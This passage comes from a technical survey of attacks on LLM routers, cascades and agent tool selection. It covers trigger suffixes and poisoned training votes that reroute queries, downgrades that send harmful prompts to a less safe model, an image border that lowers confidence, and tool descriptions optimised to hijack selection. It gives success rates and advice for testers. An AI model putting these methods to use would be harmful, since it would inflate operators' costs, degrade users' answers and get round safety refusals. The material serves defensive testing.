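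The OpenRouter result on GSM8K is uncertain. The share of clean queries sent to the strong model averaged 37% over three runs with a standard deviation of 53 points, so at least one run was very different from the others. The service may have changed its routing between runs. Tests of commercial routers should alternate clean and attacked queries on the same day, so that a routing update isn't mistaken for the effect of an attack. The result on RouterArena, a set of questions made for comparing routers, is more convincing because the strong model's share rose from 25% to 93% and the clean runs gave similar results.

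Tang and colleagues also attacked the automatic mode of GPT-5's web interface, which doesn't reveal its routing decisions. They added a suffix made for OpenRouter to 50 questions and looked for indirect signs that the routing had changed. A judge model preferred the answers to the altered questions 64% of the time. If the suffix made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 15 experiments. They also trained a classifier to distinguish GPT-5's "Thinking" answers from its "Instant" ones by their wording. With the suffix, its average score rose from 0.41 to 0.69, on a scale where known Instant answers averaged 0.23 and known Thinking answers 0.87. This suggests that many questions moved to Thinking mode. However, the suffix they published for OpenRouter contains readable words that seem to request a different, harder task, so it may have changed the answers' wording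 even without a change in routing.

### Whether some router designs are safer

Lin and colleagues conclude that simple routers are the most robust and neural networks the least. In their black-box attack, they scored many queries with several local routers and picked those most likely to go to the strong model. They then had GPT-4o extract a general opening from these queries, such as a formal description of a task. When such an opening was added to simple queries, the LLM classifier sent 69% of them to the strong model, matrix factorisation 37% and similarity ranking 30%. Those rates include queries that would have gone to the strong model without the opening.

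Other results contradict this ranking. Shafran and colleagues upgraded at least 90% of queries on the similarity-ranking router, and Zhang and colleagues got close to 90% when they repeated the attack with GPT-4o and Mixtral. Lin and colleagues ran their white-box attack, which succeeded 76.5% of the time, only against the LLM classifier. They never ran an optimised search against similarity ranking, so their ranking describes only resistance to one kind of natural-sounding opening. Tang and colleagues tried the same method and did not reproduce even that result well. It achieved 53% of the possible rise on similarity ranking and 47% on the LLM classifier. These results are not good evidence for choosing a router design on security grounds.

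Similarity ranking has an advantage against the poisoned votes described earlier, which plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. The weighting formula probably helps, because a planted vote can count at most ten times as much as an unrelated one, and the honest votes far outnumber the planted ones. Lin and colleagues also plotted the routers' decisions in two dimensions and found that similarity ranking's boundary did not separate poisoned queries from clean ones.

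The attacker gains a little by choosing which votes to poison. When Lin and colleagues poisoned random queries instead of those that most clearly suited the weak model, the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 92% on the LLM classifier and from 86% to 78% on matrix factorisation. The planted phrase had almost no effect on routers trained on clean data, so the attack's success must have come from the poisoning.

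Ordinary test queries are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. A team that trains its own router can learn more by planting a harmless phrase in a copy of the training data, retraining, and measuring how many false votes it takes for the phrase to control the routing.

### Making the cheap model unsure of its answer

In a cascade, the attacker has to make the cheap model's answer fail a check. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attacks cascades that answer questions about images and call the expensive model when the cheap model's confidence falls below a threshold. The trigger is a patterned border 16 pixels wide. The original picture is shrunk to fit inside the border, so the expensive model still gets everything it needs to answer the question.

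The attacker needs the weak model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes the probability of each next token. Many cheap models are open, so this is a realistic requirement. The attacker doesn't need to know how the cascade measures confidence, or where its threshold is. For each training image, the attack records the weak model's normal answer and its logits z_t at every token, and computes a flatter version of the same probabilities:

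q_t = softmax(z_t / T), with T usually 3.

If the model gave two options probabilities of 90% and 10%, dividing by 3 would change them to about 68% and 32%, so the model would still favour the same answer, but less strongly. The attack adjusts the border to bring the model's probabilities on the altered images as close as possible to these flatter ones. The attacker can then put the finished border around any image.

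Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested small and large versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the chosen answer, the average probability of the response's tokens, and the agreement among five sampled responses. The border lowered all three. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, Gemma's average probability for its chosen answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. The cascade sent nearly every image to the strong model, even when it normally deferred only a small share. Blurring the images had little effect. Instructing the model to argue against its first choice had a moderate effect, probably greater than that of instructions aimed at routers because the weak model reads the instruction and may follow it.

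The user also got better answers. In the Gemma cascade set to defer 10% of questions, accuracy rose from 74% to 90% on MMBench and from 40% to 55% on MMMU. A different flattening method, which pushed the model's probabilities towards complete uncertainty, gave 73% accuracy on MMBench, slightly below the unattacked cascade. The MMBench test set had only 117 images, so small differences between settings mean little.

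Cascades that handle only text have the same weakness. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, built suffixes with one part aimed at the cheap model and another at the component that checks its answers. Across 33 cascade configurations, the suffixes increased token cost by up to 149% and running time by up to 109%. The increases would probably be smaller in a typical cascade.

### What a successful attack would cost

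Suppose the shop handles 100,000 queries a month and normally sends 35% of them to the strong model. The strong model costs 2.5 cents per query and the weak one 0.1 cents, the same 25-fold gap as between the most and least expensive models mentioned earlier. The normal bill is

100,000 × (0.35 × $0.025 + 0.65 × $0.001) = $940.

If a share f of the queries carries a trigger with upgrade rate u, the extra cost is

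100,000 × f × 0.65 × u × ($0.025 − $0.001).

With u = 90% and no queries moving the other way, the bills would be:

| Queries carrying the trigger | Queries upgraded | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $940 |
| 1,000 | 585 | $954 |
| 10,000 | 5,850 | $1,080 |
| 100,000 | 58,500 | $2,344 |

A customer who adds the trigger to 1,000 queries costs the shop an extra $14, which it probably wouldn't notice. The last row requires someone to alter every customer's messages. An attacker might more plausibly send 100,000 extra queries of their own. Without the trigger, these would add $940 and double the bill. With it, they would add $2,344, about two and a half times as much.

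The possible damage depends heavily on how much the router was saving. If every query went to the strong model, the shop's bill would rise only 2.7-fold. If the shop normally sent just 4% of its queries to that model, the same attack could raise the bill almost 13-fold. This helps explain why measured results vary. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the cost of 72 queries rose from $0.13 to about $0.22 on Unify, which already sent half of them to GPT-4o. On OpenRouter, which sent almost none to GPT-4o, a successful trigger raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25.

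A tester should compare total bills rather than prices per token, because an attack can also change the length of answers. Tang and colleagues found that their suffix raised OpenRouter's average price per token 2.9-fold on RouterArena and lengthened the average answer from 356 to 740 tokens, which implies that each answer cost roughly six times as much. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, answers became half as long.

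### Which routers and models the results cover

The evidence is strongest for the four RouteLLM designs from 2024. Shafran, Zhang, Lin and Tang, each with colleagues, attacked some or all of them. Most of those tests used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mixtral or small Llama models. Tang and colleagues' more recent test of OpenRouter used a pool of strong models that included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results for Unify and NotDiamond date from 2024, and both companies may have changed their routers since. None of these studies covers models released in the second half of 2026.

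Replacing the models behind a RouteLLM-style router doesn't make it safer, because the router computes its score from the query alone. A trigger that worked last year will still work if the shop keeps the same router and threshold, and the attack would cost the shop more if the price gap between the models has grown. A new or retrained router needs a new test, because old triggers may fail against it while a new search finds ones that work.

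## Testing whether a query can force a weaker or less safe model

A downgrade attack moves queries from the strong model to the weak one. The attacker may want to make someone else's answers worse, or to get an answer the strong model would refuse to give. Zhang and colleagues tested both upgrade and downgrade attacks on the same routers, so their results show how much harder a downgrade is.

### Downgrades compared with upgrades

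The experiment used the four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. The queries were 72 questions from MT-Bench, 100 from MMLU and 100 from GSM8K, plus 250 harmful prompts. The threshold for each set was its median score, so half the queries went to each model before any attack.

Their three attacks make triggers differently. The grey-box attack reverses the goal of the search for confounder gadgets, so it keeps the trigger with the lowest score. The white-box attack uses gradients to pick replacement tokens and tries each trigger in front of real chat queries. The researchers ran it directly on only one of these routers, the LLM classifier. The box-free attack is Lin and colleagues' method, in which GPT-4o writes a readable opening based on queries that tend to go to the target model. The name is a little misleading, because the researchers picked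 those queries using scores from the same four routers they then attacked, and someone without access to the routers might do worse.

This table gives the attack success rates, which count only the queries that went to the other model before the attack.

| Router | Attack | Upgrade, GSM8K | Downgrade, GSM8K | Downgrade, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | Grey-box | 99% | 74% | 23% |
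| BERT classifier | Box-free | 90% | 39% | 14% |
| Matrix factorisation | Grey-box | 99% | 95% | 92% |
| Matrix factorisation | Box-free | 63% | 77% | 63% |
| Similarity ranking | Grey-box | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| Similarity ranking | Box-free | 79% | 18% | 10% |
| LLM classifier | Grey-box | 86% | 10% | 9% |
| LLM classifier | Box-free | 41% | 30% | 36% |
| LLM classifier | White-box | 69% | 9% | 6% |

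The columns average 80%, 47% and 33%. Downgrades also succeeded less than 60% of the time in most tests on MMLU and MT-Bench.

Matrix factorisation is the exception. On every benchmark, both kinds of trigger downgraded more than half of the queries this router would normally send to the strong model, and the readable opening worked better for downgrades than for upgrades. Shafran and colleagues had found the same weakness by accident, when their requests for the strong model caused the router to send all of its GSM8K queries to the weak one. A team that uses matrix factorisation should test downgrades as thoroughly as upgrades.

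Downgrades worked best on GSM8K, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that difficult questions are easier to downgrade. The result may also be due to the use of a separate threshold for each benchmark. The matrix factorisation router had a threshold of 0.26 on GSM8K and 0.16 on MT-Bench, so a trigger that pulled every score to about 0.20 would downgrade the GSM8K questions and leave the MT-Bench questions with the strong model. A deployed router has one threshold for all its traffic, so a test should use that threshold.

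### Triggers that send queries the wrong way

Some downgrade triggers sent more queries to the strong model instead of the weak one. With the LLM classifier, the grey-box triggers cut the weak model's share of queries from 50% to 32.5% on MMLU and to 42.9% on MT-Bench. On MMLU, at least 35% of the queries that normally went to the weak model must have moved to the strong one.

The attack success rate ignores queries that start with the weak model, so it doesn't show when an attack moves some of them to the strong model. On GSM8K, the same attack had a success rate of 10.4%, meaning about five of the 50 questions that started with the strong model moved to the weak one. The weak model's share rose by less than one percentage point, so about four other questions must have moved to the strong model. A tester should count movements in both directions and report the net change alongside the success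 rate.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the added text, which makes a query look more complex, especially if that text contains rare words. The grey-box triggers roughly tripled the perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) of the GSM8K questions, from 39 to 113. The readable openings raised it to just 44 and were the only triggers that lowered the LLM classifier's average score on these questions. In the classifier's internal representations, simple queries with an upgrade trigger looked more like complex queries than like simple ones.

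This explanation can't hold for every router, since equally garbled triggers downgraded 95% of the questions on the matrix factorisation router and 74% on the BERT classifier. The LLM classifier may be unusual because it estimates how well the weak model would answer, and gibberish at the start of a question could reasonably lower that estimate. The search method may also have contributed, because the grey-box search scores the trigger alone and never checks whether the trigger lowers the score of an actual question. However, the white-box search does check this, on ordinary chat queries, and it did no better.

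A tester can separate these effects by putting neutral text of the same length as the trigger in front of each query. If that alone raises the scores, a downgrade trigger has to overcome the rise before it can move any query to the weaker model. It also helps to try readable openings that describe an easy task, because these moved about a third of the LLM classifier's strong-model queries, while optimised gibberish moved almost none.

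### How much worse the answers get

The cost of a downgrade in answer quality depends on how many queries reach the weak model and how much worse that model is. If w is the weak model's share of the queries, and A_weak and A_strong are the two models' scores on the whole set, then

expected score = w × A_weak + (1 − w) × A_strong.

On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 58 and Mixtral scored 14. The grey-box attack on matrix factorisation moved 94.8% of the strong model's half to the weak model, which already had the other half. The weak model's share was therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.948 = 97.4%, and the expected score is

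0.974 × 14 + 0.026 × 58 = 15.1.

Zhang and colleagues measured 15.1, down from 38 without an attack. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because only about three questions in 100 still go to GPT-4o, and which three they are barely affects the result. A more even split of queries between the models would be a harder test.

| Router and condition | Weak model's share | Expected score | Measured score |
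|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, no attack | 50.0% | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| Matrix factorisation, grey-box | 97.4% | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Matrix factorisation, box-free | 88.7% | 19.0 | 18.7 |
| Similarity ranking, box-free | 56.6% | 33.1 | 35.0 |
| LLM classifier, no attack | 50.0% | 36.0 | 33.0 |
| LLM classifier, box-free | 64.9% | 29.4 | 25.7 |

The largest error is 3.7 points, for the LLM classifier under the box-free attack. Most of it was there before the attack, when the same router scored three points below the formula's prediction. The formula assumes that the router's choices are unrelated to which questions each model can answer, so 36 is also the expected score if a coin toss chose the model. On these 100 questions, two of the routers did slightly better than that and two slightly worse, but differences this small could easily be chance.

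The formula also gives the largest possible loss. If each model starts with half the queries, sending them all to the weak model lowers the overall score by half the gap between the two models' scores. How serious this is depends on the task. The loss is 22 points on GSM8K but only 6.5 on MMLU, where the models scored 73 and 60, and about half a point on MT-Bench, where they scored 7.0 and 6.0 out of 10.

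Even the GSM8K gap may be partly an artefact of how the models were tested. Zhang and colleagues measured a score of 59 for GPT-4, but Shafran and colleagues' system scored 85–90% on the same benchmark when their triggers sent almost every question to GPT-4. The two teams probably prompted the models or marked the answers differently. Testers should measure both models on their own tasks before estimating the damage.

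Suppose the shop's strong model normally handles 35,000 of its 100,000 monthly queries, and the weak model would get those queries wrong 20 percentage points more often. An attack that sent 95% of those queries to the weak model would cause about 6,650 extra wrong answers. At the prices used earlier, it would also cut the shop's monthly bill from $940 to $142, so an alert that fires only when spending rises would miss it.

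### When the calculation fails

The formula is inaccurate when the redirected queries are unusual. A good router sends the strong model the questions that the weak model can't answer, so the weak model may do much worse on the redirected queries than its overall average suggests. But if an attack redirects only borderline queries, the loss may be small.

A tester can avoid this problem by running both models on every original query. Let c(m, q) be 1 if model m answers query q correctly and 0 otherwise. Then

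expected score = (100 / N) × Σ c(R(q′), q),

where R(q′) is the model chosen under attack. This uses the actual result for each question instead of an average. If the measured score still differs from the expected one by more than the models' ordinary variation, the trigger itself is probably changing the answers.

Neither formula covers a conversation in which one answer affects the next. If the weak model misinterprets a customer's refund dispute, the strong model may carry the mistake forward when it takes over two messages later. A cascade also needs a separate calculation because the expensive model receives only the answers that fail the check.

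### Moving harmful requests to a less safe model

The 250 harmful prompts came from 50 questions in AdvBench, a collection of requests that models should refuse. Zhang and colleagues used each question as written and in four jailbreak versions. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76%. The grey-box attack on matrix factorisation put 96.2% of the prompts on Mixtral, so the expected jailbreak success rate is

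0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% = 73.5%.

The measured rate was 73.4%, up from 42.8% without the attack. Measured rates were within four points of the formula's predictions for all nine combinations of router and attack. On the LLM classifier, the grey-box and white-box attacks slightly lowered the jailbreak rate because they sent more of the harmful prompts to GPT-4o.

The calculation is less reliable for jailbreaks than for mathematics because routing and refusal can depend on the same features of a prompt. Direct questions and short, readable jailbreaks were the easiest to reroute. One method hides the request inside nested fictional scenes, and the trigger rerouted very few of its prompts when the router was the BERT classifier or similarity ranking. If the weak model refused direct questions but was fooled by fiction, the attack would mostly reroute prompts that the weak model also refuses,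 and the formula would overstate the harm. The trigger could also stop a carefully tuned jailbreak from working, or weaken a refusal without changing the route. A tester can check for these effects by sending each prompt directly to both models, with and without the trigger.

An attacker may gain little from reaching Mixtral this way, since anyone can download it and ask it the same question. A downgrade matters more if the weak model can do something a downloaded copy can't, such as look up a customer's records or issue a refund, or if the company would be blamed for what its assistant writes. These experiments measured harmful text, so they do not show whether the weak model would misuse tools more readily. The shop would have to test that separately, for example by asking both models for a refund that its policy forbids.

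### Harmful requests that go to the weak model anyway

An attacker may not need a trigger. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026) sent the 50 AdvBench questions, unaltered, to three RouteLLM routers and two commercial Amazon Bedrock routers. The RouteLLM routers chose between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B at their default thresholds.

| Router | Harmful questions sent to the strong model |
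|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% |
| BERT classifier | 8% |
| LLM classifier | 48% |
| Amazon's router for Llama models | 69% |
| Amazon's router for Claude models | 10% |

Mistral 7B complied with every harmful question and GPT-4o with none. The mixture formula therefore gives a success rate of 96% for matrix factorisation, and a downgrade attack could raise this by only about four percentage points. But GPT-4o, the strong model, complied with 60% of the questions when Kassem and colleagues rewrote them using persuasion techniques.

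The figures for Amazon's routers are harder to interpret. The Claude router sent each query to either Claude 3 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending a harmful question to Haiku is dangerous only if Haiku answers it, and the share of questions routed to Haiku doesn't show whether it does.

The thresholds in Zhang and colleagues' study support the results for the open routers. On matrix factorisation, their harmful prompts had a median score of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for MT-Bench and at least 0.24 for the other two sets. They also had the lowest median on the BERT classifier, but not on the LLM classifier.

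This changes how to read the 42.8% jailbreak rate without an attack. Zhang and colleagues got half of the harmful prompts to GPT-4o only by setting the matrix factorisation threshold well below the level that suits ordinary questions. If the router had sent only 4% of them to GPT-4o, as in Kassem and colleagues' test, the formula would give a rate of 73.4% without an attack, the same as under the grey-box attack. The comparison is rough because four-fifths of the 250 prompts were jailbreak versions, which might score differently from plain questions. Even so, a team should measure where its router sends harmful requests without an attack before it spends time on triggers.

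Kassem and colleagues think the routers respond more to a query's topic than to its difficulty. The matrix factorisation router sent GPT-4o all of their very simple arithmetic and programming questions, and 99.8% of the easy problems from the programming practice site LeetCode. The researchers also took writing, science and role-play queries that normally went to the weak model and added words about mathematics or coding. This moved 98% of them to the strong model. A harmful question phrased in everyday language contains few such words.

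Their explanation for how the routers learned this is less convincing. They looked up the five most similar training examples for each harmful question. They report that 45 of the 48 questions sent to the weak model closely resembled training examples, and call this a potential backdoor attack, but nothing suggests that anyone planted those examples. People voting on Chatbot Arena may simply have preferred an answer to a refusal, or seen no difference when both models refused. Either voting pattern would train a router to predict that the strong model has little advantage on such questions. The paper's discussion also contradicts this explanation by describing the data for AdvBench as mostly labelled for the strong model.

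### The claim that simple phrases downgraded GPT-5

On August 19, 2025, the security company Adversa AI announced in *PROMISQROUTE* that a few ordinary words could make ChatGPT's router pick a less safe model. The default GPT-5 refused a long jailbreak prompt, but when the testers added a request for a quick, informal reply to the start of the prompt, ChatGPT complied almost at once. They then selected the Thinking model by hand, and it refused after nearly a minute. They concluded that the added words had moved the prompt to a smaller model.

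The evidence consists of a handful of conversations, with no success rates or repeated trials. In an earlier attempt, the testers asked for GPT-4o by name, and Adversa AI concedes that it could not be sure which model replied. A fast answer is weak evidence of a downgrade, since asking for a quick reply might also make the same model answer faster. The added words could also have helped the jailbreak succeed without changing which model received the query. The system was also changing at the time. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that OpenAI had fixed buggy routing within days of the launch.

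The Decoder reported that ChatGPT began to show which model had written an answer when the user hovered over the Regenerate button, which gave outsiders a partial way to check the routing. OpenAI added this label along with manual Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. Adversa AI does not report using the label. A better test would send the jailbreak about 50 times in each mode, with and without the added words. If the words raised the success rate as much in Fast mode as in Auto, the router would not explain the increase.

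OpenAI's description of the router makes part of the claim plausible. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and what the user explicitly asked for, such as harder thinking. A request for a quick answer could therefore have affected which model it chose, as intended for an ordinary question. It would be a misroute if OpenAI's policy required the reasoning model to handle such a prompt however the user worded it.

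Tang and colleagues' experiments on ChatGPT also suggest that added text can change the route, although theirs pushed questions towards Thinking mode.

The claim that the router sent prompts to models without safety training conflicts with OpenAI's system card. The card describes a choice between a fast model and a reasoning model, with mini versions taking over when a user reached a usage limit. It lists no older models among the router's options and states that all the GPT-5 models received safety training. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* nevertheless reported that a query might go to GPT-3.5. The article quotes Adversa's chief executive but includes no response from OpenAI.

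The fast model was still easier to jailbreak. In OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, these were the shares of unsafe answers:

| Type of request | Reasoning model | Fast model |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

If an attacker moved every prompt about non-violent crime from the reasoning model to the fast one, the unsafe share would rise by about six percentage points. This loss of safety is real but far smaller than the gap between GPT-4o and Mixtral. The increase would be even smaller if the router already sent some of those prompts to the fast model.

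Later work has made the claim look better supported than it is. Zhang and colleagues present it as a case of malicious attackers hijacking GPT-5's router, but their source is Adversa AI's own post. They also take the figure of $1.86 billion in annual savings from that post. Adversa AI made such estimates by assuming a billion requests a day at public prices and guessing how many went to each model, and it warns readers not to treat them as ground truth.

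Nobody can now repeat the test in ChatGPT under the same conditions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for Free and Go users on December 11, 2025, saying it wanted to give them more choice. It retired both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In June 2026, Plus and Pro users got a setting that controls whether the fast Instant mode can switch to a higher level of reasoning.

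By late October 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users mostly chose how much the model should think, while Business accounts kept a setting for automatic extra thinking. Pro subscribers on the $200 plan who used up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance were moved automatically to GPT-5.6. Fallbacks like this let an attacker force a downgrade without any crafted text. If the shop's assistant switches to the weak model whenever the strong model's quota runs out, someone who floods it with difficult questions can move every other customer to the weak model. A tester should use up the quota on purpose, then repeat the safety tests on the fallback model.

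### Expert selection inside one model

Two papers from May 2026 describe attacks on a different kind of routing, inside a single mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each token. Xu, Belguith and colleagues (2026), in *RouteHijack*, found that refusals depend heavily on a small group of experts, and built suffixes that steer the model away from them. Across seven models, this raised the average jailbreak success rate from 7.1% to 69.3%. Fei, He and colleagues (2026), in *MISROUTER*, prepared similar attacks on open models and sent them to six commercial services. Combined with an existing jailbreak method, their attack succeeded 39.7% of the time, compared with an average of 20.8% for ordinary jailbreaks. These attacks don't involve an orchestrator. Its log would show the same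 model at the same price per token before and after, so a test that compares routes would miss them. The shop could detect them only by checking the answers, as with any other jailbreak.

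## Testing whether a tool or agent can win tasks through its description

An attacker who works through queries has to send or alter each one. An attacker who publishes a tool or agent writes its description once, and every supervisor that connects to it reads that description when choosing between specialists. This attacker needs no access to customers' messages and may know nothing about the systems that install the tool or agent.

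### Reaching the shortlist and then winning the task

The shop's supervisor reads the descriptions of all four specialists, so a malicious tool only has to be chosen over them. In a library of thousands of tools, the retriever must first shortlist it. ToolHijacker, an attack that Shi and colleagues designed for such libraries, uses one part of the tool's description, R, to get the tool shortlisted and another, S, to get the language model to choose it.

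If the retriever shortlists the tool for 95% of tasks and the model chooses it in 90% of those cases, the attack success rate is

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

If the retriever shortlists the tool for 190 of 200 tasks and the model picks it for 171 of those, the model's selection rate is 90%. This rate must be calculated only from tasks where the retriever shortlisted the tool. Forcing the tool onto every shortlist gives a different measure, because it adds tasks the retriever would have missed, and the model may be less likely to pick the tool for those.

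The attacker in this study can't see or query the target system, so they build a stand-in with their own retriever, language model, tool descriptions and five sample requests. Shi and colleagues wrote the two parts in two ways.

The gradient-free version needs only ordinary access to a language model. The model reads the five requests and writes R as a general description of a tool that could handle them all. A search then improves S:

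1. An attacking model writes two variants of each current version of S.
2. The stand-in model chooses a tool for each of the five requests, once with each variant in place.
3. The search stops if a variant wins all five.
4. Otherwise, it keeps up to ten of the best variants, shows the attacking model how they did, and repeats.

The gradient-based version swaps individual tokens, so it needs open models whose internals the attacker can inspect. For R, it raises the average similarity between the description's embedding and those of the five requests. For S, it lowers

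L = L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃, with α = 2 and β = 0.1.

L₁ falls as the stand-in model becomes more likely to give the full answer that selects the malicious tool, L₂ falls as the tool's name becomes more likely, and L₃ falls as S reads more like ordinary text. The search also varies the tool's position in the shortlist so that S works wherever the tool appears.

Shi and colleagues tested both versions on MetaTool, which has 199 tools, and ToolBench, which has 9,650 after they removed duplicates and blank descriptions. They chose seven tasks from each and worded each task in 100 ways. The retriever shortlisted five tools. The table shows the share of requests that went to the malicious tool.

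| Model choosing the tool | MetaTool, gradient-free | MetaTool, gradient-based | ToolBench, gradient-free | ToolBench, gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 100% | 93% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 100% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 96% | 78% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83% | 79% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 93% | 92% | 88% |
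| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 92% | 79% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 92% | 85% | 84% |

On MetaTool, the malicious tool made the retriever's shortlist for every request. On ToolBench, the gradient-free version made the shortlist for 95.1% of requests and GPT-4o chose it for 85.1%, so GPT-4o chose it about 89.5% of the time when it was shortlisted. The same calculation gives 96.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the attack's failures with GPT-4o therefore happened when the model chose another tool, while most of its failures with Claude happened because the retriever left the malicious tool off the shortlist.

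On one MetaTool task, Shi and colleagues tested each part of the description alone. With only R, the tool reached every shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it just 5% of the time in the gradient-free version and never in the gradient-based one. Because R mostly describes what the tool does, this test is close to a control with an honest description, and it suggests that S accounts for nearly all of the complete gradient-free text's 99% success rate. With only S, the tool reached 65% of shortlists and was chosen for 63% of requests, so GPT-4o almost always chose it when it was shortlisted.

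Five familiar, handwritten prompt injections, including commands to ignore earlier instructions, did much worse, winning between 0.4% and 32% of requests with GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the retriever, which rarely shortlists text unrelated to the task. A tester who only pastes stock injections into a description will therefore underestimate the risk. The gradient-free version is a better starting point, partly because it is less sensitive to the attacker's guesses. On the single task used for these comparisons, it won 92% of requests when the attacker had only one sample request, compared with 32% for the gradient-based version.

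The defences they tested did little to stop the attacks. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only from a protected part of the prompt, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. The gradient-free attack still succeeded at least 92% of the time against StruQ and 90% against SecAlign. Both defences target injected instructions, but the malicious descriptions contained no obvious instructions.

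Detection also failed on most of the 28 malicious descriptions. One method asks a model to repeat a secret phrase while reading the suspect text, on the theory that an injected command would distract it. This method caught none. Measuring the perplexity of the whole description caught one, and measuring it in short stretches caught six. On ToolBench, the short-stretch method caught two malicious descriptions but also flagged about 290 legitimate ones.

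### How much wording alone can change

An attacker may not need a search. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. They ran each of 258 test cases in both orders because order alone strongly affected which copy the models used. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy listed in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never used the second.

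The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited and original copies. A model could call both, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1, edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Says the tool is the most effective and asks for priority | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Says developers actively maintain it | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
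| Says Google developed it | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| Says 100,000 users trust it | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
| Adds a usage example | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Makes the description longer | 49.4% / 37.4% | 38.2% / 38.0% |
| Combines several edits | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

The models completed about as many tasks correctly with the edits as without them, since both copies did the same thing. A test that scores only the final answers would therefore not detect the change in which copy the models used. Among the ten models in the wider comparison, the edits had the strongest effect on o4-mini, a reasoning model. It used the copy described as the most effective in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, but results from a single reasoning model are weak evidence for that.

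In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested similar wording against more competitors. They put one manipulated MCP server alongside five others offering the same function, across eight functions and five models. When the server's description opened with a claim to be the best tool in the world, the models chose it for every query in almost all settings. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in four advertising styles, and repeatedly combine and revise the results to make them look less suspicious. Invented expert endorsements worked best, winning at least 95% of queries on average with DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, but only 22.5% with GPT-4o.

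The weaker results are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that an unmanipulated server would win one query in six. But a model that always picks the first server would give that server 100% and the others nothing. They used only ten queries per function, and in 23 of GPT-4o's 32 results with the advertising styles, the model chose the manipulated server either all ten times or not at all. A tester may therefore learn little more from ten similar queries than from one. GPT-4o's average of 22% across the four styles is not good evidence that the styles affected its choices.

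Reviewers may have trouble spotting the subtler wording. Five LLM judges flagged 37.5% of the descriptions that claimed to be the best, 10% of the originals and at most 5% of the polished advertisements. But the advantage might shrink if everyone advertised. When six of eight competing time servers used manipulated descriptions, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini chose a plain one every time. Wang and colleagues tested this with only one function, so a supervisor's designer should not count on the same effect elsewhere.

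### What the attacker needs to know about the task

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, searched for persuasive names, descriptions and input schemas together. A language model drafts a batch of tools, the attacker measures how often an agent picks each one, and the best become parents of the next batch. The ranking uses

v = p + λ(p − p_parent),

where p is the share of sample queries the tool wins, p_parent is its parent's share, and λ sets how much improvement counts. With λ = 1, a tool that rose from 40% to 60% scores 0.8 and ranks above one that stayed at 70%, which scores 0.7. This favours lines of wording that are still improving.

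The tools were tested in ten simulated workplaces, including one for portfolio management. In the targeted condition, the attacker knew the agent's field and its existing tools. The success rate is the share of attacker-controlled tools that the agent invoked.

| Model | Targeted, plain request to an LLM | Targeted, with search | Untargeted, plain request to an LLM | Untargeted, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
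| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% | 95.6% | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.4% | 94.8% | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.4% | 94.5% | 25.6% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4% | 81.4% | 6.8% | 23.1% |

The paper's headline range of 81% to 95% covers only targeted attacks. For Qwen and GPT-4o-mini, knowing the competing tools mattered more than the search. Just asking a language model for an attractive tool was enough to get most of the targeted attacks' success. A tester can therefore get a useful first result in an afternoon by giving a model the public descriptions of the shop's specialists and asking it to write a competing one.

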